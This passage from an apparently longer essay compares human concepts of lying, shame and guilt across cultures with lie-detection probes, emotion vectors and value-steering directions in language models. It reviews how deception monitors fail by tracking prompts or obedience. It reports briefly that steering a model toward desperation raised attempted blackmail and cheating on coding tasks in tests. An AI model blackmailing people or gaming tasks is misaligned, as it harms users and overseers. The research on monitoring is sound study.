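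The contrast with other languages is clearest for the nurse who confuses the operations. American, Arab and Hungarian respondents gave this mistake average scores between 1.94 and 2.97, compared with 4.59 in Indonesia. But some Indonesians may not have seen the mistake as wholly innocent, since they commented that the nurse had pretended to know the answer or that the consequences were serious. The difference was reversed for the girl who really was ill. Indonesian respondents gave her an average of 3.27, compared with between 4.67 and 5.95 in the earlier studies.

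### Lying among the Mopan Maya

The anthropologist Eve Danziger found a sharper contrast among the Mopan Maya of southern Belize, most of whom live by subsistence farming. *Danziger on Grice* (Speranza, 2011) reproduces much of her 2010 article. Danziger told 15 Mopan speakers, one at a time and in Mopan, a story adapted from Coleman and Kay. Thirteen middle-class, college-educated Americans heard it together in English and wrote down their answers.

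In the story, a man who wants to go drinking tells his wife that he is going to see his younger brother. She believes him and repeats this to her mother. On the way to the village, the man happens to meet his brother. After each event, Danziger asked whether the statement was a lie, using the Mopan word *tus*.

| Statement | Americans who said "lie" | Mopan speakers who said *tus* |
|---|---|---|
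| The husband's, when he first makes it | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15 |
| The wife's, which is false but sincere | 0 of 13 | 13 of 15 |
| The husband's, after he meets his brother | 13 of 13 | 2 of 15 |

The two Mopan speakers who still called the husband's statement *tus* at the end also judged it by the facts. They argued that he had met his brother by accident and had not gone to see him, so his words were still false.

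*Tus* carries blame, if anything more than *lie* does. Danziger asked nine of the Mopan speakers whether *tus* was good, bad or in between, because comparing it with *lie* would be misleading if it simply meant "falsehood", without any blame. Eight said it was bad and one said it was good. Of the 13 Americans, five said lying was bad and eight said it was in between.

The story separates falsity from disbelief and intent to deceive, but it doesn't separate those two from each other, because the husband both disbelieves what he says and means to deceive, while his wife does neither. The samples are also small, and the two groups differ in schooling as well as language. Danziger deliberately chose very different groups, and thought it quite possible that educated Mopan speakers would answer much as the Americans did.

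Danziger's observations of daily life agree with the experiment. A neighbour, distraught at a friend's death, vowed to catch the early bus to the funeral but did not appear the next morning. Danziger's hostess said the neighbour had told *tus*, although the vow had seemed sincere to Danziger. Another friend was shocked to learn that the events in Disney's *The Jungle Book* had not happened, and seemed to think that the film must then be *tus*. Mopan has everyday words for wanting, believing and knowing, but according to Danziger, Mopan people assign blame by the damage done and give little weight to what the person had in mind.

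### How far the differences go

Belief still comes first in most of the languages that researchers have tested with Coleman and Kay's method. Erut (2021) reports in *Lying* that Arabic speakers in Mecca follow the English order of belief, intent, then falsity, while Spanish speakers in Ecuador rank falsity second and intent third. Erut's own research found that intentions affect judgments of lying in a wide range of communities.

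Erut found that the Shuar-Achuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, unlike people in 13 other populations, judged false predictions to be lies whatever the speaker believed. Erut suggests this is because they think that some people, such as shamans, can know the future and that nobody should assert what they don't know. But they didn't treat every broken promise as a lie. If a mayor promised to attend an event and didn't come, they called it a lie unless an earthquake had intervened. Danziger's hostess made no such allowance for the neighbour who missed the bus. The Shuar-Achuar and Mopan words for lying therefore seem to differ from each other as well as from the English one.

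Languages also vary in whether they have separate expressions for a lie and for the act of lying. Erut notes that Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish lying from unknowingly saying something that is a lie. Annotators in those languages might need a longer question than "Did this person lie?" to know which one they are judging.

The best evidence for agreement across cultures comes from *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?*, a study of 3,660 people in ten countries, including China, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and the United States. Participants read statements that were literally true but implied something false, like the answer about the ex-boyfriend. Their judgments followed a very similar pattern across the countries, and people judged some of these true statements to be lies. The sample is much larger than Danziger's or Adha's, and the result counts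 against any claim that concepts of lying differ completely between cultures. But the study didn't include Belize or Indonesia, and judgments about misleading truths don't show whether people count an honest mistake as a lie, so cultures could still disagree about that.

### An English probe tested on lies in other languages

The strongest result for a shared direction for lying comes from *Rift*, where a linear probe trained to separate lies from honest answers in English transferred perfectly to four other languages. The test used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Rift* trained the probe on each activation's cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral English prompts, rather than on the activation itself.

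Prompts that elicited lies averaged 72.9 tokens, while those for honest answers averaged 42.8, so the probe might simply have detected length. To rule this out, the paper padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to 72.9 tokens in every language. The AUROC remained 1.0. But padding is an imperfect control. In a separate test of transfer between models, from Qwen to Phi-3-mini, it reduced the AUROC from 0.96 to nearly zero. The paper does not establish whether length explains this drop or Phi-3-mini reacted to the filler itself.

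Prompts matched for length can still differ in content. *Rift* mostly elicited lies by asking the model to play a fiction game in which a known fact was wrong and to stay in character, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe could separate lies from honest answers by detecting the invitation to make something up. Such a probe would also work in Russian and Chinese, because the invitation keeps its meaning in translation.

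The paper acknowledges this problem when it reports transfer between subjects such as geography and history. As a check, it used a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so they had evidently learned more than the wording of one template. But 0.873 is well below a perfect score of 1.0, and the paper does not report this check for the four other languages.

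Steering also suggests that the direction partly represents fiction. In eight attempts, adding the direction while the model answered factual questions never produced a plausible lie. At high strengths, the output read like fantasy, with "Snowfall" in place of Everest. A direction from the bluffing game was no better at producing lies.

*Rift* calls the transfer across languages its strongest and cleanest result and describes the signal as language-independent within the precision of its measurements. It also says that all the lies were instructed, so the result may not extend to a model that deceives without being told to.

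### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose that a model represents the three components separately. Let *f* be 1 if a statement is false, *b* be 1 if the speaker disbelieves it, and *i* be 1 if the speaker means to deceive, with 0 otherwise. A linear probe gives the score

s = w_f f + w_b b + w_i i

where the three weights say how much the probe depends on each component. If every positive example is an ordinary lie, its score is w_f + w_b + w_i. If every negative example is an honest truth, its score is 0. Any weights with a positive sum will therefore give an AUROC of 1.0. A probe that detects only falsity will do as well as one that detects only intent.

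Falsehood, disbelief and intent to deceive still occur together when the examples are translated into Russian, so perfect transfer shows only that some feature that separated the English examples also separates the Russian ones.

Two other cases would tell the probes apart. An honest mistake, like the wife's statement, scores w_f. An accidental truth that the speaker means as a lie, like the husband's statement once he has met his brother, scores w_b + w_i. To rank these two as the Americans did, a probe needs

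w_b + w_i > w_f

and to rank them as most of the Mopan speakers did, it needs

w_f > w_b + w_i

No set of weights can satisfy both.

The weights also depend on the negative examples. If every negative example were an honest mistake, the statements on both sides would be false, and falsity would drop out of the difference in means. *Rift* made this kind of comparison between two versions of GPT-2, separately from its work on language transfer. One version had learned correct answers but gave wrong ones when its prompt contained a trigger, while the other had learned only the wrong answers. A measure of activation complexity was more than twice as high for the first. This suggests that contradicting stored knowledge has an internal effect beyond that of being wrong. However, only the first version's prompts contained the trigger, which could account for some of the difference.

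### Eight lie detectors and the flat-earther

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on role-play in September 2026. They asked three models about 1,486 facts, first as a normal assistant and then in one of 15 personas who reject the facts in question. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the state in George Orwell's *1984*. This gave 8,916 answers, half of them true and half false.

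When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the character is sincere, but the model would normally say that the Earth is round. Von Klinski and colleagues count such an answer as a lie because they define lying by what the model consistently says as a normal assistant. They concede that these answers are not clear examples of deception, but include them because a user who reads false information faces much the same risk whatever caused it.

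At first, the true answers followed the normal assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt, as may have happened in *Rift*. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built tests in which the true and false answers differed in some way besides truth. One prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

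The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples. It includes a version of the plain-statement probe that the researchers adapted to chats.

| How the probe's training examples were made | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
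| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
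| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

Most of the probes seemed to work until the true and false answers followed the same prompt. The probe that used the question "Did you lie?" then fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest. On the bracket test, every probe but one scored below 0.5. The exception had ranked true and false answers in the wrong order in the original comparison, so its better score here gives little reason to trust it.

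The researchers conclude that current lie detectors are far from reliable and often track obedience or the likelihood of an answer. They trained a new probe on simple facts and added questions whose prompts required the wrong answer, so that obeying meant answering falsely. The probe scored 0.980 with different prompts, 0.976 with the same persona prompt and 1.0 on the bracket test. They warn that it may still fail when some other property correlates with truth.

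None of this shows whether a probe tracks falsity or disbelief. The researchers wanted to test knowledge that the model clearly had, so they discarded every question that the normal assistant got wrong. In the remaining data, a statement contradicts the assistant's usual answer exactly when it is false. The labels also don't depend on intent, since an answer counts as a lie even if the model is openly playing a character or following an order to say "no".

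### Mistakes in mixed Hindi and English

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type every day. Singh made the Hinglish questions from Hindi ones by keeping the grammar and replacing up to about 40% of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English equivalents. Three models each answered 5,674 questions in Hindi, English or Hinglish, for a total of 17,022 answers.

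Probes trained on clean Hindi or English text worked well on the Hinglish answers, with AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991 for Hindi and 0.876 to 0.939 for English. Singh suggests that the Hindi probes did better because the mixed questions kept Hindi grammar. Singh concludes that the truthfulness signal persists when the languages are mixed, but wants the result confirmed on sentences that people wrote.

"Truthfulness" here means getting the answer right. The models weren't told to lie, so their wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes. Singh labelled an answer correct if its token-level F1 score against a stored answer was at least 0.5. This score combines the share of the answer's words found in the stored answer with the share of the stored answer's words found in the answer. If the stored answer has two words, a four-word answer containing both scores 0.67 and is labelled correct, while a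 seven-word answer containing both scores 0.44 and is labelled incorrect, although it may be equally correct.

This labelling problem may partly explain some extreme results. Less than 1% of Mistral's Hindi and Hinglish answers counted as correct, compared with 60.9% of its English ones. Only 17 of its 2,242 Hindi answers counted as correct, so the model's AUROCs are uncertain.

### Cases that separate the components

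The next table lists cases that could show what a probe tracks, and whether each study tested them.

| Case | False | Disbelieved | Meant to deceive | *Rift* | von Klinski and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | Yes, but not with the language-transfer probe | Only from the persona's point of view | Yes |
| Accidental truth told to deceive | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
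| Fiction or role-play | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, labelled as lies | Yes, labelled as lies | No |
| Polite untruth | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Fiction and polite untruths have the same entries for Coleman and Kay's three components, though English speakers usually treat them differently. Unlike a novelist, a guest who praises a dull party is asserting something. The components don't capture this difference because Coleman and Kay assumed that the speaker was making an assertion. A probe could group the guest with the novelist, and Danziger's report suggests that the Mopan word covers both.

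One of von Klinski and colleagues' tests comes close to separating falsity from disbelief. The prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with her view. An answer of "42" is therefore true but disbelieved by Nora, while "13" is false but sincere. The new probe and three of the earlier ones gave every correct answer a higher honesty score than every wrong one.

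If Nora is the speaker, these probes match the Mopan emphasis on facts and conflict with the English emphasis on belief. If the speaker is the assistant playing Nora, it knows that the answer is 42, so "13" is both false and disbelieved, and the Mopan and English criteria would give the same result. The meaning of the English word "lie" doesn't determine whose belief counts when one speaker is playing another, and von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's belief.

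A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by using questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which this study discarded. Suppose a model, when asked plainly, always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is an honest mistake. If it then says "Canberra" to deceive someone, it has told the truth by accident. The researcher could score both answers with a probe trained on ordinary English lies, then translate the two episodes into other languages and ask native speakers which one contains a lie.

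## Shame, guilt and emotions that lack a word

Rarámuri, an indigenous language of northern Mexico, has one word for both shame and guilt, while Chinese has at least eight common words that dictionaries translate as one or the other. Yet research on emotions provides the best evidence that people with very different vocabularies can share much of the structure underlying their words.

Western psychologists usually associate shame with being exposed as inadequate and wanting to hide, and guilt with having harmed someone and wanting to make amends. People feel either emotion when they think they have fallen short of a value.

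### Emotions that share a word

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, searched data on 2,474 languages for colexification, the use of one word for more than one concept. Persian *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while *dard* in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both grief and anxiety. Colexification often arises when people consider two concepts similar, so Persian speakers may see grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

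The researchers drew networks of 24 emotion concepts, linking two concepts if any language used the same word for both. The more languages did so, the stronger the link. They drew one network for all languages together and one for each of 20 language families. An algorithm then sorted the concepts in each network into communities, which are clusters of concepts linked more strongly to each other than to concepts outside the cluster.

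The researchers compared pairs of families with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two sets of communities are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. The average for emotion words was only 0.09, rising to 0.22 when the researchers kept only the communities that resembled each other more than chance would predict. Colour words, analysed the same way as a check on the method, scored 0.35 and 0.41. Families therefore vary more in how they group emotions than in how they group colours.

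Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. Language families that were geographically farther apart tended to agree less, although the correlation was modest (−0.26).

The families still shared something important. Jackson and colleagues had 200 people online rate the concepts on six qualities, then used the ratings to predict which community each concept belonged to. They left out one quality at a time and measured how much worse the predictions fitted the data. The table shows the average loss of fit on the Akaike information criterion, a standard way to compare statistical models.

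| Quality left out | Average loss of fit |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness (valence) | 323.5 |
| Physiological arousal | 208.8 |
| Approach or avoidance | 35.8 |
| Certainty | 30.3 |
| Dominance | 26.2 |
| Sociality | 7.4 |

Pleasantness mattered most in 13 of the 19 language families for which this analysis worked, and arousal mattered most in the other six. Ratings from a single group of people therefore helped predict how unrelated languages around the world group their emotion words. This is strong evidence for a common ordering and fits well with component universalism.

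But it reveals little about shame and guilt, because its 24 concepts included shame and regret but not guilt. The emotion networks therefore could not show whether a language has one word for shame and guilt or two.

### One word for two patterns of feeling

In *Emotion without a word*, Breugelmans and Poortinga (2006) studied shame and guilt among Rarámuri speakers and Javanese villagers. Javanese has separate words for the two emotions, but Rarámuri speakers generally used *riwérama*, their word for shame, for the feeling of guilt too. A dictionary offered two Rarámuri translations of "guilt", but speakers used one for legal responsibility and the other for whoever or whatever had started something.

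Interviewers asked 54 Rarámuri to describe situations in which they had felt *riwérama*, and 63 Javanese to describe situations of shame or guilt. The researchers then removed the emotion words and asked Dutch and Indonesian students how much shame and guilt they would feel in each situation. The students expected to feel more guilt than shame in 34% of the Rarámuri situations, so *riwérama* covers many cases that other people would call guilt.

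In the main study, 229 Rarámuri and 213 Javanese each rated how strongly they would react in three of these 18 situations. The reactions included blushing, wanting to hide, feeling responsible and wanting to apologise. The researchers then mapped the reactions for each group, placing two reactions close together if they tended to be strong in the same situations. An earlier map, based on students from several countries, had shame reactions, such as hiding, on one side and guilt reactions, such as apologising, on the other.

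Of the 28 reactions on the Rarámuri map, 19 fell in much the same places as on the students' map. Situations that made the Rarámuri feel they had done damage also made them want to apologise, while different situations made them want to hide. They distinguished two patterns of feeling, although they had one word for both. This is experimental support for the reply that people can have a concept without having a word for it.

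The other nine reactions did not match. Blushing went with shame for the students but with guilt for the Rarámuri. Feeling powerless and small went with shame for the students but with guilt for both the Rarámuri and the Javanese, and wanting to change one's behaviour showed the reverse pattern. A single map accounted for 61% of the variation in the positions of all 28 reactions, and 86% without these nine. Shame and guilt each seem to have a core that the groups share, but some of the reactions associated with them differ between groups.

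The design also somewhat favours finding agreement between the groups. The researchers used reactions that had already separated shame from guilt among students, and situations that Dutch and Indonesian students had rated alike. The study could show that the Rarámuri make the students' distinction, but it would probably have missed a distinction that only the Rarámuri make.

### Many words for shame

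Chinese has a much finer vocabulary for these feelings. *Social-functional Characteristics of Chinese Terms Translated as "Shame" or "Guilt"* (Liu and Giner-Sorolla, 2023) describes a 2004 study in which Li, Wang and Fischer collected 113 Chinese terms related to shame from a dictionary and native speakers. Another group of speakers sorted the terms by similarity, and two main groups emerged. One described the state of the person concerned, including guilt and loss of face, and the other covered reactions to shame, including disgrace, shamelessness and embarrassment.

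The division between these groups puts guilt and loss of face on the same side, so it differs from the English division between shame and guilt. Many of the 113 terms were proverbs or figures of speech, and some were only associated with shame, so 113 is higher than the number of separate emotions Chinese speakers name in ordinary conversation.

Liu and Giner-Sorolla chose a more manageable set, the eight terms that dictionaries translate as "shame" or "guilt" and that appeared more than once per million words in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Five are usually translated as "shame" and three as "guilt". Forty Chinese speakers recalled experiences that fitted the terms, then rated each experience on questions such as whether it was public or private and whether it concerned morality or competence.

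The researchers wrote eight scenarios based on these ratings, then asked 85 Chinese speakers which Chinese terms fitted each scenario and 83 English speakers which English terms did. In both studies the Chinese terms formed two large groups, one resembling shame and the other guilt. Some terms closely matched their English translations, while others had distinct profiles. So for these common words, Chinese seems to make roughly the same broad division as English and several finer ones within it.

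Other research supports the same conclusion. Liu and Giner-Sorolla cite a 2013 study by Silfver-Kuhalampi and colleagues in which people in 34 national samples distinguished translations of "shame" and "guilt" in very similar ways. Participants linked shame with exposure and withdrawal, and guilt with concern for others and repair.

English speakers can also notice distinctions that their language doesn't name. In a 2000 study, Frank and colleagues gave Americans nine scenarios based on five Chinese forms of shame, and the Americans distinguished the five forms in their ratings. But Chinese speakers had not checked that the scenarios matched those forms.

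The psychologist Tim Lomas has compiled long lists of "untranslatable" words related to well-being, such as German *Sehnsucht*, a strong desire for an alternative life. These lists are a good way to find distinctions that a set of English emotion words would leave out. They can't show how common such gaps are, because Lomas chose the words for being hard to translate. They also don't show how native speakers apply the words to borderline cases.

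### Emotion vectors from English words

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed directions, which they call emotion vectors, for 171 English emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, on 100 topics, with instructions not to use the word or its direct synonyms. To find the vector for *guilty*, the researchers averaged the model's activations on the guilty stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

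The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the score for *terrified* in the model's later layers.

Steering with the vectors also changed the model's behaviour. Adding the desperation vector made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while adding the calm vector made both less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the vectors in real time. Strong activation of the desperation or anger vector could trigger closer checks on the model's output, a human review, or steering towards calm. They stress that these results do not show that the model feels anything.

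The vectors have much the same broad structure that Jackson and colleagues found in human vocabularies. The direction along which they differ most accounts for 26% of their variation, and the next for 15%. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated at 0.81 with rated pleasantness and the second at 0.66 with rated arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this very surprising, and expect a much simpler model of word meanings to show similar structure.

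Shame and guilt are close together in this space. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, *ashamed* and *guilty* were in the same cluster of 32 words, along with *lonely*, *jealous* and *sad*. *Embarrassed* was in a cluster dominated by fear. The word "shame" is also among the five tokens that the *guilty* vector promotes most. When the researchers steered the model with that vector and asked how someone felt, it answered, "He feels ashamed and guilty."

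A guilt monitor built this way might therefore react to shame even in English. The choice of contrast probably contributes to this, as it did for calm in Scherbakov and colleagues' example. Subtracting the shame stories, instead of the average of all 171 emotions, would isolate the difference between guilt and shame.

### Emotion spaces in more than one language

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested whether models represent emotions similarly across languages. They calculated a model's average activation for each emotion, first on neutral sentences rewritten to express that emotion, then on eight collections of human writing in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1, the two sets of averages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 for English and 0.94 for the other languages. Across all five models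 tested, the figures ranged from 0.83 to 0.94.

Individual texts were much harder to classify. Linear probes that used the shared emotion space identified the right emotion in only 39% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. The collections differed in more than language. The German texts, for instance, were plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, while the French ones were written for children. This makes the agreement between averages more impressive, but it also means that a small difference between two languages would be hard to interpret.

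In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built separate English and Chinese spaces for 26 emotions in two models. For each emotion, they took words that people associate with it in that language, then used a second network to break the models' activations into simpler features. In Gemma-2-9B, the English space contained 8,249 features and the Chinese one 7,947.

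They compressed each space to three dimensions and plotted thousands of words in it. In both languages, the words' positions correlated significantly with ratings of pleasantness and arousal. Words for the same emotion formed clusters, which is less surprising because the compression used the emotion labels. But the word lists came from associations in each language, so the similarity between English and Chinese is better evidence than it would be if the lists had been translated from English.

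### Frustration in English, French and Spanish

*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) is closer to the human research on vocabulary than the other comparisons of models are. It used personal stories that people had posted online in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin, in which each writer named the feeling in a phrase such as "I feel uplifted". These are close to native labels, since the writers chose words for their own emotions.

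The researchers took the 200 most common emotion terms in each language and up to 20 passages for each term. They averaged the model's activations on the term itself, then linked terms with similar averages to form a network. They did this with Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

They compared the results with the networks that Jackson and colleagues had built from dictionaries. In all three models, the English, French and Spanish terms fitted the Indo-European network better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, than the Mandarin terms did. The probability of a difference this large by chance was between 0.011 and 0.031. This suggests that the models have learned something about how each language groups emotions, rather than applying the English grouping to all of them.

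Earlier research on people found that English *frustration* is close to anger, while its French and Spanish translations are closer to weaker, more withdrawn feelings. The table shows each word's nearest neighbours in Qwen3-8B and their cosine similarities, with the French and Spanish neighbours translated into English.

| English *frustrated* | French *frustré* | Spanish *frustrado* |
|---|---|---|
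| annoyed (0.74) | offended (0.54) | discouraged (0.64) |
| irritated (0.72) | irritated (0.51) | desperate (0.60) |
| upset (0.63) | disappointed (0.49) | distressed (0.58) |
| angry (0.63) | helpless (0.49) | annoyed (0.56) |
| furious (0.62) | furious (0.49) | disappointed (0.56) |

The Spanish list fits the earlier finding well. The French list is less clear, because "furious" was among the five nearest neighbours in every model.

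This difference could matter for the monitors that Sofroniew and colleagues propose. *Desesperado* ("desperate") was among the five nearest neighbours of *frustrado* in all three models, but *desperate* was never among those of *frustrated*. A desperation monitor with its threshold set on English text might raise more false alarms when a Spanish speaker is merely frustrated. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and methods of computing directions.

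Ries and colleagues also put all 800 terms into one network. At first the terms grouped mainly by language, and only 13% to 27% of translation pairs fell into the same community in the models' middle layers. After the researchers removed the general similarity between words of the same language, 61% to 81% did, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance. One community in Qwen3-8B then contained *ashamed*, *guilty* and *embarrassed*, with their usual Mandarin translations and several related French and Spanish words.

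Finally, the researchers trained probes on the models' activations to predict how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. For Spanish and French words, the probes predicted pleasantness ratings of the English translations better than ratings from lists for the original languages. This may mean the models place Spanish and French emotions on a partly English scale. The evidence is weaker for French because not all the French ratings came from native speakers, and they varied much less than the English ones. Mandarin did not show the same pattern.

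### Why pleasantness and arousal are not enough

Shame and guilt are both unpleasant and may be about equally intense. A model could therefore match human ratings of pleasantness and arousal perfectly in every language while distinguishing shame from guilt in only some of them.

A small example shows how. Suppose a model represents emotions with three features: pleasantness, arousal, and a third that is positive for wanting to hide and negative for wanting to make amends. In language A, the model represents the two emotions as

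shame = (−3, 1, 1)

guilt = (−3, 1, −1)

In language B, it represents both as (−3, 1, 0). The first two numbers are identical throughout, so a study of pleasantness and arousal would find perfect agreement between the languages. The cosine between shame in A and shame in B is

(9 + 1 + 0) / (√11 × √10) ≈ 0.95

which is about as high as the typical similarity between languages in Scherbakov and colleagues' story experiment. Yet the model cannot tell shame from guilt at all in language B. Subtracting guilt from shame makes the problem visible, because it gives (0, 0, 2) in language A and (0, 0, 0) in language B.

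The emotion vectors in Claude could represent such differences, because the two main directions account for only 41% of the variation between them. The remaining 59% includes whatever separates emotions that are similarly unpleasant and intense.

None of these four model studies was designed to test whether models separate shame from guilt the same way in each language. Ries and colleagues come closest, but their method only shows that the words belong to the same broad community. Words in the same community can still differ in meaning, and they can differ more in one language than in another.

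Some of the material for a test already exists, because Chinese and English speakers have both chosen words for Liu and Giner-Sorolla's eight scenarios. Eight scenarios are too few to compute a reliable direction, but they could be used to check directions computed from other stories in each language. If a model distinguishes shame from guilt as people do, the difference between its scores for the two emotions should follow the English speakers' choices in English and the Chinese speakers' choices in Mandarin.

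The same test would not work in Rarámuri, because speakers would probably apply *riwérama* to both kinds of story. They could instead say whether the person in each story would want to hide or to make amends. These labels would preserve a distinction that Rarámuri speakers make but their word for the feeling does not express.

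## Twelve Chinese social values as directions

Most of the value directions described so far started from English words or examples, but *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from dilemmas that a language model wrote in Chinese. The researchers, a different group from the one behind the 2024 study of seven values, translated the dilemmas into five other languages and computed a direction for each of 12 values. Directions found in Chinese also steered models in other languages. This could mean that the languages share the 12 concepts, or that the directions capture a much more general idea of good conduct.

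### From newspaper topics to directions

The 12 values fall into three levels. The table shows some of the motives that oppose each value in the dilemmas.

| Level | Value | Some opposing motives |
|---|---|---|
| National | Prosperity | Envy of talent, extreme individualism |
| National | Democracy | Centralised decision-making, abuse of power |
| National | Civility | Vulgar culture, hedonism |
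| National | Harmony | Hegemony, emotional conflict |
| Societal | Freedom | Over-regulation, extreme collectivism |
| Societal | Equality | Racial superiority, nepotism |
| Societal | Justice | Trading money for power, nepotism |
| Societal | Rule of law | Power over the rules, "freedom and enjoyment" |
| Personal | Patriotism | Worship of foreign things, extreme individualism |
| Personal | Dedication | Laziness in governance, enjoyment |
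| Personal | Integrity | Strategic concealment, personal image |
| Personal | Friendliness | Revenge, accumulating personal wealth |

The original list names only the values, so the researchers had to find their opposites. They relied mainly on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which describes ten broad human values and the conflicts between them, such as choosing for oneself versus conforming. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law each matched a single item in Schwartz's scheme. Democracy matched a wider region that includes independence, creativity and choosing one's own goals. Prosperity, which here means national economic and military strength, had no match. The researchers also added some opposites to suit Chinese conditions.

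To get settings for the dilemmas, the researchers extracted 200 topics per value from news reports in *People's Daily*. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote the dilemmas in Chinese, each with one action that upholds the value and one that gives way to the opposing motive. Two graduate students checked all 19,200 dilemmas for realism, a clear conflict and fit with Chinese norms, and the researchers kept the 14,400 that both approved. Five more students, one per language, checked the translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic. The full dataset has 86,400 items.

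Each direction is the difference in means between actions that uphold the value and actions that oppose it, scaled to length one. The researchers computed a direction for every layer and steered with those from the half of the layers where the two means were furthest apart. On dilemmas held out from this step, the directions separated the two kinds of action with an average accuracy of 84%, ranging from 75% to 92% across the values.

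### Support and steering in four models

To measure support for a value, the researchers showed a model a dilemma and the action that upholds the value. The model rated from 0 to 4 how closely the action resembled its own choice. The table gives the average ratings before steering on a 100-point scale, with the gain from steering in brackets.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
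| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Ratings depended on both the model and the language. The two Qwen models were fairly consistent across languages, though they supported freedom less than Llama did. Llama's support was notably weaker in Arabic. Mistral scored lowest in Chinese, perhaps because its training text was mostly English. But it scored highest in Russian, so weakness outside English can't be the whole explanation.

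In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to build resorts that would bring in money but might destroy wildlife habitats. Building them counts as upholding freedom, specifically local governments' freedom to choose their own path of development. Mistral rated this action 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese gave priority to natural resources and wildlife. Two people could disagree about that priority while agreeing on what freedom is, so differences in support between languages don't show that the concepts differ.

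Steering raised the ratings in all 16 combinations of model and language, by 5.87 points on average. The average falls to 4.0 if two large gains are excluded. The three combinations that started lowest gained the most. With steering, Llama's Russian ratings reached 99.8, close to the maximum.

A second measure was the model's support for the action that upholds the value when it was shown both actions. On this measure, the effect of steering Qwen3-8B varied greatly between values. Steering towards the rule of law raised support by 15.6 points in Chinese and 29.2 in Japanese. Steering towards democracy raised it by 5.4 points in English and 7.7 in Japanese but by only 0.7 in Chinese. Steering towards prosperity, which is not a very sensitive subject, also raised support by only 1.4 points in Chinese, so the political sensitivity of the word "democracy" may not explain its small gain in that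 language.

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues applied directions found in Chinese to dilemmas in five other languages, and ratings rose consistently. The researchers cautiously interpret this as a sign that the languages partly share representations of values.

### The Party's list

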